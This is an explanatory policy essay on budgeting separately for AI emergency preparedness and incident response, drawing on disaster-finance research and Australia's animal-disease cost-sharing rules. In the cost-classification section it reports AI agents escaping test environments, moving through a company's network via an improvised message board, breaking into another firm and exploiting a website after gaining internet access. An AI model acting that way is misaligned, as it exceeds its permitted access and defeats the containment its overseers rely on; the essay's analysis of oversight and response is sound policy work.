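# Separate budgets for AI emergency preparedness and incident response

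## What preparedness and response spending mean for AI failures

AI emergency preparedness is the work that governments and AI companies do before a serious failure of an AI system to make the failure less likely, or to help people notice it sooner or handle it better. Incident response is the work they do because a particular failure has occurred: containing it, investigating it, notifying the people affected and repairing the damage. Preparedness spending goes mostly to staff, tests and exercises, and it recurs every year whether or not anything goes wrong. Response may cost nothing for years and then a great deal within days. A government or company can pay for both from one budget or keep a separate budget for each.

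Research on AI emergencies mostly focuses on three kinds of failure. The first is loss of control, which the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The second is an AI-enabled cyberattack, in which the attacker relies on an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks faster or on a larger scale than human hackers could. The third is an AI-assisted biological attack, in which a model gives someone the knowledge they lacked to make or obtain a dangerous pathogen. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) counts these three among the four most severe classes of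 AI threat. The fourth, concentration of power, unfolds less like an emergency and has drawn less emergency planning.

### The phases of an emergency

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how China has extended its phases of emergency management to AI. China's Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and rebuilding. Officials have long used this sequence for natural disasters, severe accidents and public-health incidents. In February 2025 the Chinese leadership added "artificial intelligence security" incidents to the National Emergency Response Plan, on a list of areas for mass monitoring and prevention that also includes earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity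 standards, issued guidelines that apply the same four phases to generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The committee asks providers to invest in preparedness.

Zhang and colleagues then propose what each phase could include for the most capable models. Under prevention and preparedness, developers would decide in advance which safeguards each dangerous capability requires and set up channels to the authorities. Under monitoring, they would test models regularly and watch for suspicious queries, while companies that rent out computing power would look for signs of an AI system copying itself. Response would include cutting off access to the dangerous model, repairing what developers can and reporting the incident. Recovery would include an investigation that looks for causes without assigning blame, followed by revised safety policies and regular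 exercises based on past incidents.

Two things about that list would seem odd to a treasurer. It puts exercises under recovery, although they can be held without an incident and most other authors count them as preparedness. Its recovery phase is also entirely about learning and leaves out compensation and physical repair, which a finance ministry would expect to find there. In their comparison with fire, Zhang and colleagues say they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes.

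Other countries divide the sequence differently. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study of the US federal government, list the five "mission areas" of the American system: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. For AI they prefer a simpler process in which an official receives information about a threat (detection), recognises it as a threat and passes it to senior people (escalation), and the government intervenes (response). This process can fail at any step. In one of their examples, a junior official receives a worrying report about a model and does not know whom to tell.

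The step from warning to response matters most for funding, because somebody has to decide that an emergency has begun before anyone can open an emergency fund. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a graded scale for that decision. Level 2 means isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings that point the same way. Level 4 means widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment by the AI system and measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures no longer work. A government could in principle tie funding to such a scale, but Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

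### What preparedness consists of

Somani and colleagues give the most practical list for loss of control, in three groups.

- Detection: governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for spotting it, researchers build standardised benchmarks, and governments improve the sharing of information, including the tracking of large computing resources.
- Escalation: developers write down who calls whom and rehearse it in regular exercises, while governments consider compulsory incident reporting and set up protected channels for whistleblowers.
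- Containment: developers prepare measures that they can apply quickly and adapt, researchers work on better ones, and governments strengthen the security of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which amount to the model itself).

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, would pay for the escalation plans and containment measures on the list. The state would pay for reporting schemes and whistleblower channels. Government bodies that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would share some of the work.

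Wasil and colleagues also want government officials to interview researchers at the top three to five developers regularly, perhaps monthly. They want the government to run a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, place auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and set up a dedicated preparedness office. Nearly all of the cost is payroll, and these measures only work if the same people stay year after year.

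Preparedness spending can fund exercises that simulate an AI crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian institute Mila developed together. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members responding to the crisis. Some preparedness costs even less. A government can name in advance the institution that will lead in each class of crisis, and check which contacts with AI companies, vendors and allied regulators it could call on. Mengesha and colleagues describe both steps as relatively budget-neutral.

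Mengesha and colleagues examined whether a government could improvise its response to an AI crisis. They listed 65 capabilities it might need, such as containing a deployed model, and assessed 13 of them, asking whether a competent government could manage each without preparation within the timescale of a given scenario. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 were indispensable at once, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. The evidence is thin, because the researchers did the scoring themselves, with at most two ratings per capability, and they consider the results tentative. But the general finding is plausible. If it is right, a government that waits for a disaster before spending heavily will be able to buy few of the capabilities it needs in time.

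Some AI failures leave almost no opportunity for response. Wasil and colleagues point out that nobody can "unrelease" a model's weights once a foreign state has stolen them or the developer has published them. They therefore focus mostly on prevention in their scenarios of stolen weights and biological weapons. In their loss-of-control scenario, the government can do more after the failure but has little time. They argue that within the first 48 hours it should halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights and bring AI and national-security experts together.

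### The vocabulary of paying for it

Public finance has its own terms for money that an organisation protects, holds back or collects for emergencies. These terms matter because the rules attached to a sum of money can determine whether it is useful.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced budget | Money that rules reserve for one purpose and that nobody may move without a set procedure | A school keeps its trip fund apart from the heating bill and needs a governors' vote to touch it |
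| Contingency fund | Money that an organisation sets aside in advance and releases only when a defined event occurs | A household has savings that it opens only if the boiler or the car breaks down |
| Trigger | The condition or official decision that releases money from a contingency fund | A mechanic confirms that the car will not run |
| Reimbursement | Payment to a responder, after the event, of eligible costs it has already met | An employee buys a train ticket for work and claims the fare back |
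| Baseline cost | Spending that an organisation would have incurred without the incident | A family buys its weekly groceries, flood or no flood |
| Incremental cost | Spending above the baseline that the incident caused | The same family pays for a hotel while the house dries out |
| Levy | A compulsory charge on an industry, which the collector sets aside for a stated purpose | Every stallholder in a market must pay towards the night watchman |
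| Liability pool | An arrangement in which several firms share the cost of compensating victims of an accident at any one of them | The taxi owners of a town split the bill whenever one of them injures a passenger |

Ring-fenced money can be spent only on its designated purpose, but the holder may spend it at any time. With a contingency fund, the holder must also wait until a specified trigger occurs. Reimbursement requires the responder to have enough cash to act first and claim the money back later.

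### Two budgets and who fills them

In the simplest layout, a government keeps two budgets. It spends the first every year on standing work such as testing staff, hotlines, exercises and security. It spends the second only after a trigger occurs, to cover the extra costs of the incident, such as overtime, outside specialists, emergency computing power and repairs. A developer can divide its own accounts the same way.

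A government without a separate response budget has to approve money after an incident, and until it does, responders can spend only what they already have. Congress used the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 to fund the response of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal civilian cyber-defence agency, to the SolarWinds breach, in which intruders had reached government networks through a software supplier. By then, the breach had been public for three months, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Last Mile Cybersecurity* (2026). Legislators can move faster than that. The CARES Act, the first large American relief package of the COVID-19 pandemic, took slightly over a week from the start of negotiations to the president's signature, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).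 Even a week, however, is several times longer than the 48 hours that Wasil and colleagues allow for the first steps after a loss-of-control warning.

The money for either budget can come from four sources. Taxpayers fund government agencies and usually cover the shortfall when an emergency fund runs out. Developers pay for their own safety and security work, and a state can make them pay for more of it through a levy, or for other people's losses through liability rules and pools. Insurers pay when a policy covers the event, and they recover the money through premiums. Victims bear any loss that no one else covers. The two budgets can draw on different sources. For example, a state could fund preparedness through a levy on developers and response through taxes.

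### Which AI preparedness reports deal with money

Most of these papers include no plan for funding. The recommendations in the published summary of the RAND report by Somani and colleagues do not cover who should pay or how. Zhang and colleagues set out measures for all four Chinese phases but no financing mechanism for any of them. Wasil and colleagues urge the US government to "invest more resources" in briefings, hearings and training, but they name no sum and propose no fund. Mengesha and colleagues explicitly leave the question aside. Their method ranks priorities but does not allocate resources. It also does not determine when a government should invest, which they call "a deliberate non-goal, and a real limit."

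Two think tanks have estimated the cost of standing capacity, which belongs to the preparedness budget that a government spends every year. CNAS estimates in an appendix that a CAISI with 100 staff would cost $59.2 million a year, while the Institute for Progress estimates that even a "limited" CAISI would need $26 million.

Nobody in this group has estimated the cost of incident response, perhaps partly because it has been studied so little. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for managing loss-of-control incidents, notes that very little work addresses what to do after an AI system has begun operating outside human control. The CNAS report has a chapter on incident response, but most of what it covers (playbooks, exercises, a centre for sharing threat information) is work that people do before an incident, so it counts as preparedness here. CNAS's full list of recommendations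 includes adequate funding for CAISI but no response fund. CNAS analysts have since described OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026 as the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment, which is a reason to want such a fund. The chapter's most expensive-looking proposal, for which CNAS gave no cost estimate, is a board to investigate AI incidents, with subpoena power and full-time members. Its predecessor for cyber incidents completed only three major investigations, partly for lack of resources.

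## Why preparedness is underfunded, and whether a separate budget helps

A government that pays for preparedness and response from the same budget must decide each year how much of it to spend preparing for emergencies that have not happened yet. Elections tend to favour spending on response. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) measured the size of this effect for natural disasters in the United States.

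### How voters treat disaster spending

Healy and Malhotra matched county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with federal disaster spending and recorded damage in the three years before each vote. They counted crop-loss payments, family grants and debris removal as relief, and flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning as preparedness. They compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for national swings, damage and the previous result.

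Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, and the researchers estimated that each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Presidents seem to have responded to this incentive, since counties that had backed the president's party got more relief but no more preparedness money. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

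Healy and Malhotra also found that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage in the next cycle, or about $49.4 million. That is $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar spent within four years. Including the benefits in later cycles, and assuming 4% interest and 6% annual depreciation, they estimated a total of about $15 per dollar spent.

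The $15 estimate is uncertain. The standard error on the damage estimate is large enough that the four-year figure could plausibly be anywhere between about $1.60 and $13. The estimate is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next dollar buys less if officials fund the most urgent projects first. When they separated out spending meant to improve the response itself, such as training for first responders, they could not detect any reduction in damage from it. Their figures cover only property and crops, so they would not include lives saved by a better-trained crew. Still, most of what researchers propose for AI (escalation plans, exercises, standing staff) is more like training than like a levee. The study is good evidence that some preparedness spending has a very high return, but it does not estimate the return for AI.

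Several explanations for the voters' behaviour failed when Healy and Malhotra tested them. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when an administration began and finished them within one term, and they ignored large projects as well as small ones. Spending just before an election counted no more than earlier spending. The recipient did matter, since voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but showed no response to collective relief such as debris removal. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness delivered that way.

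That result makes the lesson for AI less obvious. Much of the response to an AI incident would go on containment, investigation and repair rather than payments to voters, so response, like preparedness, might win few votes. Blame for a poor response could still lead governments to spend more on it. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that relief had grown partly because critics of the government's handling of the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on its failures to help victims afterwards.

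A disaster can make preparedness popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians approved $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control with 64% of the vote. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there ranked flood protection as their top concern. The surveys asked different questions, which exaggerates the drop but probably doesn't fully explain it. A government that wants a lasting preparedness budget may have a year or two after a disaster to pass one.

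### Whether voters dislike preparedness or overlook it

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the idea that voters do not want preparedness. They argue that election results show what voters reward, and that voters cannot reward spending they have never heard of. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention, which in this paper includes preparedness, ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

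They then asked respondents to judge an imaginary governor who was seeking re-election and had or had not raised spending on prevention or relief. They said that the governor who spent more had "increased taxes and cut other government programs to pay for it". Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending did.

The researchers spelled out the record of an imaginary governor, so the result may not hold for a real governor whose flood budget nobody has read about. The sample was also not random. But Gilens and colleagues also have some evidence from real votes. They found 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 that legislatures had called on disaster preparedness alone. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of legislative referendums in general. Eleven is a small number, and some of these votes followed a disaster, when support would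 have been highest.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Voters may well favour preparedness when asked about it but still give no credit for it in an ordinary election. Politicians also misread voters, as legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparedness, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor.

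Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, offer a gloomier account. In their mathematical model, voters are rational but cannot see a politician's motives. They know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect them at high rates anyway and would punish one who spent more. One reading is that voters cannot tell a useful flood barrier from a favour to a contractor. Gilens and colleagues tested a version of this explanation, and their respondents did not consider the risk of misspent funds an especially strong reason to prefer relief.

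What a separate budget could achieve depends on why preparedness is underfunded. If voters merely overlook preparedness, publicity might solve much of the problem, and a protected budget would mainly stop officials from neglecting something the public wants. If voters distrust it, the budget would also need published results and outside audits. In either case, an incumbent who quietly moves money from preparedness to response runs little risk at the next election.

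### Lowering the chance of a loss and lowering its size

Voters aside, a government or company has to judge whether preparedness is worth the money to it. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker gave economists the standard terms for this in a 1972 article. Self-protection is spending that makes a loss less likely. Self-insurance is spending that makes the loss smaller if it comes. Market insurance moves money from good years to bad ones without changing the likelihood or size of the loss. Ehrlich and Becker wrote about individuals, and *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) extended the terms to whole countries and their security.

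AI preparedness includes both self-protection, such as guarding model weights against theft, and self-insurance, such as a rehearsed plan for shutting down a deployed model. A contingency fund resembles market insurance because the money reduces the damage only if trained people are ready to use it.

Insurance can also weaken the motive to prepare, which is called moral hazard. In Ehrlich and Becker's reasoning, as described by the blog Healthcare Economist, a fair price for each dollar of net cover is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the yearly chance of a loss. That is about 2.04 cents at a 2% chance and 1.52 cents at 1.5%. An insurer that can see a customer's precautions can lower the price to match. An insurer that cannot see them charges everyone the same, so customers have less reason to take precautions. A public response fund that paid out equally to careful and careless developers would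 weaken their motive to prepare in the same way.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose an AI failure would cost $50 billion and has a 2% chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. If spending $100 million a year on preparedness cut the chance to 1.5%, the expected loss would fall to $750 million. Society would avoid $250 million in expected losses each year by spending $100 million.

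Now suppose the body that must pay for preparedness bears only 25% of any loss. It might be a developer whose assets would run out long before it had compensated everyone, or an agency whose own budget would take only part of the damage. Its share of the saving is $62.5 million, so it would lose $37.5 million a year by preparing. It therefore declines, and society misses out on a net gain of $150 million.

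All of this depends on the assumed fall in risk from 2% to 1.5%. The table varies that fall and keeps everything else the same.

| Fall in yearly risk (percentage points) | Expected saving to society | Saving to a body bearing 25% | Outcome at a cost of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $50 million | $12.5 million | Not worth buying for anyone |
| 0.2 | $100 million | $25 million | Society breaks even; the body declines |
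| 0.5 | $250 million | $62.5 million | Worth buying for society; the body declines |
| 0.8 | $400 million | $100 million | Worth buying for society; the body breaks even |
| 1.0 | $500 million | $125 million | Worth buying for both |

The incentive problem exists only if the programme lowers the yearly chance of an event by between 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points. Below that range, the programme wastes money whoever pays for it, and a protected budget would keep funding the waste. Above it, the body would prepare without any pressure. A government can't learn from experience where a real programme falls. A 2% yearly chance means one event in 50 years on average, and a 1.5% chance means one in about 67, so a government could wait a century and still not know whether its spending had lowered the risk.

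The same $100 million might instead pay for better containment. If that left the chance of a disaster at 2% but cut the loss from $50 billion to $37.5 billion, the expected saving would again be $250 million. A cautious treasury should prefer containment because it also reduces the worst-case loss. Containment is probably easier to test as well, because an exercise can show whether a team can shut a system down in six hours but not whether a disaster has become half a percentage point less likely.

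### Expected rescue

The 25% share in the example can come from an expectation that someone else will pay, as well as from law or bankruptcy. The economist James Buchanan described the general problem in a 1975 essay, "The Samaritan's Dilemma". As ProMarket explains, economists usually use the term when a benefactor gives money to people in need who do not use it to improve their position. Because the recipients know the benefactor would rather help than stand by, they have less reason to look after themselves.

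*Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* points out that Buchanan did not assume the benefactor was kind, and argues that altruism alone cannot produce the dilemma. This is relevant to AI emergencies because a government would step in after a serious failure largely to protect people other than the developer. It could hardly let an uncontained system keep running to teach the developer a lesson, so a threat to withhold help would not be credible.

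In the example, a developer that had to bear the whole $50 billion loss would spend $100 million to save $250 million. If it expects the government to cover 75% of any loss, its own saving falls to $62.5 million and it no longer spends the money. The government's expected bill is then $187.5 million a year higher than with the preparedness in place, so the government would gain even if it paid the whole $100 million itself. If the two split the cost evenly, both would gain. Rules for sharing costs after an incident can also restore some of the developer's motive to prepare, provided that everyone knows them beforehand.

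### The case for earmarking, and the case against

Earmarking dedicates particular revenue to a particular purpose. A ring-fenced budget restricts what its money may buy, and the money can come from earmarked revenue, such as a levy, or from general taxation. *Earmarking State Tax Revenues* (Michael, 2012), a policy brief for Minnesota's House of Representatives, distinguishes both from automatic spending authority, which lets an agency spend the money without a fresh vote. The difference matters to emergency planners because earmarked money that still needs a vote may sit in an account while an agency lays off its testers.

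Buchanan also made the classic argument for earmarking in *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963), which compares paying for public services from a common fund with giving each its own tax. A voter who faces a single tax bill cannot ask for more flood defence and less of something else, but separate taxes put a price on each service. He developed the theme in *Public Finance in Democratic Process*, which treats taxing and spending as parts of one decision and examines what voters believe they are paying.

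The preparedness referendums come close to testing this idea. Voters give presidents no credit for preparedness spending that is hard to see in the federal budget, but they have mostly approved such spending when a ballot paper stated its purpose and cost. This supports earmarking as a way to get preparedness money approved, though it does not show whether the money is then well spent.

Critics of earmarking worry that a protected programme does not have to compete with better uses of the money and can outlive the threat that justified it. Politicians may also favour earmarks for electoral reasons. In the model in *Earmarked Taxation* (1999), a parliament that wants votes chooses earmarking more readily than one that wants to maximise welfare, and the public pays inefficiently high costs as a result. Electoral motives can distort preparedness spending too. Healy and Malhotra suggest that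 airline security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 may have received too much attention because voters could see it.

Their spending figures also show how a loose definition can undermine a protected budget. Federal preparedness spending, including the fire department grants that grew after those attacks, rose from $1.75 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $3.55 before the 2004 election. Excluding firefighting, it fell from $1.59 to $0.53. A rule that protected "preparedness" as a whole would have appeared to work while the money for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes shrank by two-thirds. The same could happen to a budget for "AI security" if one alarming cyberattack drew money away from biological or loss-of-control work.

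Earmarking can also slow an agency down in an emergency. If an agency can spend its money only on readiness and has no funds for response, its staff may need permission to transfer money before they can respond. Wasil and colleagues allow 48 hours for the first steps, which leaves little time for a transfer request.

### Whether earmarked money adds to the total

Perhaps the most damaging objection is that earmarking changes nothing. Money is fungible, meaning one dollar can replace another. In an example from the Mercatus Center, a state spends $100 on education from its general fund and then dedicates $50 of new revenue to education. Spending could rise to $150. But without breaking any rule, the legislature can cut the general fund contribution to $50, so that education still gets $100 and the other $50 goes elsewhere.

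Researchers have tested this mostly on American state lotteries, whose profits often go to schools by law, and their results disagree. *Does Earmarking Matter?*, a study published by Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that a dollar of lottery profit earmarked for education raised education spending by about 36 cents more than a dollar that wasn't earmarked. In theory, earmarking should have made no difference in the states it studied, because their education spending far exceeded the lottery money. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue* cites one estimate that each earmarked dollar added 50 to 70 cents to school spending per pupil, but also cites other scholars who think that states invest less in education over time.

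Earmarks can also change what a field spends its money on. *Supplement or Supplant?*, by Bell, Wehde and Stucky, found that when lottery money was earmarked for higher education, total funding rose slightly and merit-based financial aid rose a great deal, while need-based aid fell.

The evidence outside education is also mixed. In a study for the Mercatus Center, George Crowley and Adam Hoffer found that earmarking did little to raise spending on the intended purpose but increased government spending elsewhere. Afonso (2015) describes the earlier research as conflicting in *Leviathan or Flypaper*, a study of local sales taxes for transport.

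The most encouraging case for a new field involves money that was not earmarked. Singhal (2006), in *Special Interest Groups and the Allocation of Public Funds*, studied the payments that American states received from a legal settlement with the tobacco industry. Although the states could spend the money on anything, the median state went from spending nothing on tobacco control to spending $2.30 per person. Singhal attributes this to dealings between politicians and interest groups that can help raise money for government. Organised pressure may therefore achieve some of what people expect from an earmark, but it is unclear who would apply that pressure for AI preparedness once a disaster was no longer in the news.

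The studies suggest that earmarking money for a purpose usually raises spending on it, but not necessarily by the full amount. AI preparedness has less general funding than schooling does, so a legislature has less to withdraw when earmarked money arrives. If a government spends $20 million on AI preparedness and a new levy brings in $60 million for it, total spending must rise by at least $40 million, provided that the government spends the levy on real preparedness. But because the field is growing, the levy could also displace future increases in general funding, and nobody would record the loss. A government that would have raised its own contribution from $20 million to $50 million may cite the levy as a reason to leave it at $20 million.

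### Which objections a rule can answer

A legislature can limit the open replacement of general funding with earmarked money by releasing the earmarked money only while general funding stays above a stated floor. The floor should rise at least with inflation. This prevents cuts, but no rule can force a government to make an increase it might have made without the earmark, because nobody can prove what it would have done.

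Lock-in is manageable if the rule reserves money for a purpose without fixing which programmes receive it, and has an expiry date that forces the government to justify the amount again. The firefighting grants are a reason to add a second safeguard, a minimum share for each main class of threat. Minimum shares bring back some of the rigidity and will sometimes be wrong. For AI, the shares probably need review more often than the total, because a test that is useful this year may be worthless in two years.

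The objection about speed is the easiest to answer. A separate response fund removes much of the need to take money from preparedness, and standing permission can let preparedness staff work on an incident immediately. The response fund can pay for their extra hours and for temporary replacements.

A government cannot use a spending rule to work out whether its $100 million lowers the yearly risk by 0.1 points or by 0.5, and so whether the budget deserves protection. Ring-fencing the budget also gives a developer that expects to be rescued no reason to pay into it. A legislature can repeal its own rule, and Healy and Malhotra's evidence suggests that few voters would punish it.

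## Deciding which costs are preparedness and which are response

A government or developer with separate budgets for preparedness and response has to decide which one to charge for each expense. An engineer who spends a week tracing what an AI system did on another company's servers earns the same salary as in any other week, so an accountant could charge that week's salary to either budget.

The usual rule is the incremental-cost test, under which the response budget pays only for spending above an agency's baseline. The test's weakness is that an agency can cut its readiness staff in quiet years, which lowers its baseline, and then bill the response budget for the people it has to hire in a crisis. Australia's rules on animal disease are meant to prevent this.

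### How Australia sorts the costs of an outbreak

Australia's Emergency Animal Disease Response Agreement dates from 2002. Its members include the federal government, the eight state and territory governments and 14 national livestock and horse industry bodies. When a serious disease such as foot-and-mouth breaks out, they share the cost of eradicating or containing it, in proportions that depend on the disease. The current text, Animal Health Australia's *Government and Livestock Industry Cost Sharing Deed* (2026), separates these shared costs from "normal commitments", the routine costs of being able to detect and respond to an outbreak, which each member pays itself.

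A state that wants to share its costs goes through five steps.

1. It notifies a national committee of technical representatives within 24 hours of learning about a suspected outbreak. A state that misses the deadline loses its right to payment unless the members' National Management Group decides that it acted appropriately.
2. It investigates at its own expense, which includes farm visits, early laboratory tests and the first tracing of animals. The members can later share compensation to owners from this period, and diagnostic costs if the management group agrees.
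3. Its chief veterinary officer writes a response plan that separates normal commitments from the additional costs of the outbreak.
4. The management group approves the plan and sets a spending limit. Its approval is the trigger for cost sharing.
5. The state pays its own bills and claims the shared part back each month, with evidence. An independent auditor checks the claims.

According to Animal Health Australia's *EADRA cost sharing*, eligible costs include wages for additional staff, overtime for existing staff, and "backfill" (paying someone to do the normal job of a person who has joined the response). They also include laboratory tests, logistics and essential equipment. The members do not share the cost of recovery or indirect losses such as lost income.

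The rules are less clear on capital costs. The deed lists them among the costs that members share, while the *EADRA cost sharing* page excludes vehicles and buildings. A fund for AI incidents would need to decide whether to share the cost of computer chips, because a developer that buys chips for an investigation can still use them afterward.

### Setting the baseline by capability

Animal Health Australia's *Normal Commitments for Parties to the Emergency Animal Disease Response Agreement* (2020) sets the Australian baseline by what each member must be able to do, not by what it spent last year. A state must have access to diagnostic services at all times, be able to open a control centre at short notice and employ enough trained people to investigate. Every member must train staff and take part in regular exercises. The other members must approve each member's list of commitments, and they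 review the lists at least every five years.

Members can't share the cost of meeting these obligations, "regardless of how the obligations are met". Suppose a state has agreed to keep ten vets ready for outbreaks but has cut the team to six, and an outbreak needs 25. The state needs 19 more vets but can claim for only 15, because the baseline is the ten it agreed to keep rather than the six on its payroll. It must pay for the other four itself, which at $1,000 per vet per day comes to $240,000 over a 60-day outbreak.

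This removes the reward for cutting, but the state still keeps the four salaries it saved in the quiet years, and it may save money overall if outbreaks are rare. The agreement therefore also relies on members monitoring each other. They report every year on whether they are meeting their commitments and must be able to prove each claim. The other members can expel an industry body that breaks the deed by unanimous agreement, but the expulsion clause does not cover governments.

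These checks are weaker than they look because members assess themselves and many of the commitments are vague. Animal Health Australia expects that independent assessment may come later. A state must have "appropriate numbers" of trained staff, which is much harder to enforce than the ten vets in the example. Even this wording took years to agree on, and members discussed normal commitments at every workshop from 2003 to 2016 before they had endorsed a list for everyone.

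AI developers and governments do not seem to have a comparable agreement. The RAND list of detection, escalation and containment measures could serve as a first draft. The commitments should be specific enough to test, such as a commitment that a developer can shut down a deployed model within six hours. A five-year review would be far too slow for AI.

### Sorting the costs of an AI incident

The table shows how the test would sort ten common costs, assuming that the developer or agency has agreed on a baseline and that somebody has declared an incident.

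| Cost | Preparedness pays for | Response pays for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Routine tests before and after release | Extra tests of the model involved, to explain what it did | Clear |
| Log retention | Storing records for the agreed period | Keeping records longer because investigators need them | Doubtful |
| On-call staff | The rota and the first look at every alert | Overtime and backfill after the declaration | Doubtful |
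| Retainers with response firms | The annual fee | Hours beyond those the fee covers | Doubtful |
| Reserved computing power | Keeping the capacity available | Extra capacity that the developer rents for the incident | Doubtful |
| Exercises | Everything | Nothing | Clear |
| Forensic review | Tools, training and general lessons | Finding out what happened in this incident | Clear |
| Notifying victims | Contact lists and draft notices | Identifying and contacting the people affected | Clear |
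| Patching | Routine updates and lasting improvements | The emergency fix for the flaw involved | Doubtful |
| Paused training run | Staff and chips that the developer was already paying for | The direct cost of stopping safely, but not lost income | Doubtful |

The forensic review is easy to classify only if the investigators know where the review should end. Australia treats reviewing a response afterwards and correcting the weaknesses it exposed as normal commitments. An AI developer could likewise charge its reconstruction of an attack to response and its general review of security to preparedness.

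Log retention is hard to classify because a developer chooses how long to keep its records. If it normally deletes them after a year and keeps some for longer at an investigator's request, the extra storage is a response cost. But if it normally deletes them after a week, nobody could investigate much, and the extra storage makes up for preparedness it should already have had. The agreed baseline should therefore include a minimum retention period.

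On-call staff have to check alerts before anyone knows which ones matter. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June 2026, which responders at OpenAI traced to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the Australian rule, OpenAI would pay for the initial check whatever the result. This is reasonable, since the rota exists to check alerts, but an employer could save money by keeping the check short. If the developer reported promptly, a fund could reduce that risk by covering overtime from the time of the first report, much as the Australian members can share compensation from the date of first notification.

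A retainer is a fee that secures a specialist firm's help in advance. The fee is a preparedness cost because the developer pays it whether or not an incident happens, and any hours the firm bills on top are response costs. The classification is less obvious when the fee includes some hours of work, say 200. Those hours are still a preparedness cost when an incident uses them up, because the developer has already paid for them, and response costs begin with the 201st hour.

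Reserved computing power raises a similar problem. If a developer moves chips from a training run to an investigation, it receives no new bill, but the training run falls behind. Under the Australian arrangement, members share the cost of replacing a vet who joins the response, but not the vet's ordinary wages. A response budget could likewise pay for replacement chips if the developer rents them, and pay nothing if it lets the other work wait. The developer would then bear the delay, which would give it some reason to prevent the incident.

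Patching is hard to classify because a good repair usually leaves a system better than before. OpenAI described an incident at Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for several developers. A configuration mistake in a test gave a model internet access, and the model appears to have exploited a basic weakness in an outside website. Irregular paused the tests, investigated and added safeguards to its testing environment. The investigation is a response cost, and the added safeguards are mostly preparedness. Correcting the original mistake is harder to classify, because it stops the harm, as a response does, but the firm should have configured the test properly from the start. A company should pay for such a correction from its own response budget at once, because speed matters more than classifying the cost correctly. A public fund should refuse to reimburse it.

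The paused training run could be the most expensive item in the table. OpenAI has paused training of its most powerful models after another containment failure, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A developer in this position keeps paying for staff and chips, and it may lose sales because its next model is late. Animal Health Australia's *Cost sharing EADRA* would exclude the lost sales, because members share only direct costs. They do not share the income that businesses lose, even if a response plan stops the movement of livestock across the whole country.

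The best argument for paying is that the public may need a pause, and a developer that bears the full cost will hesitate to order one. The Australian agreement compensates farmers whose animals the authorities destroy for the same reason, so that reporting a disease leaves nobody better or worse off. But a farmer has usually done nothing to cause the outbreak, whereas a developer has built the system that failed. Covering lost sales as well would bring back the problem of expected rescue. The case for compensation is stronger when a developer pauses at a government's request because of a failure at another company.

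### OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity

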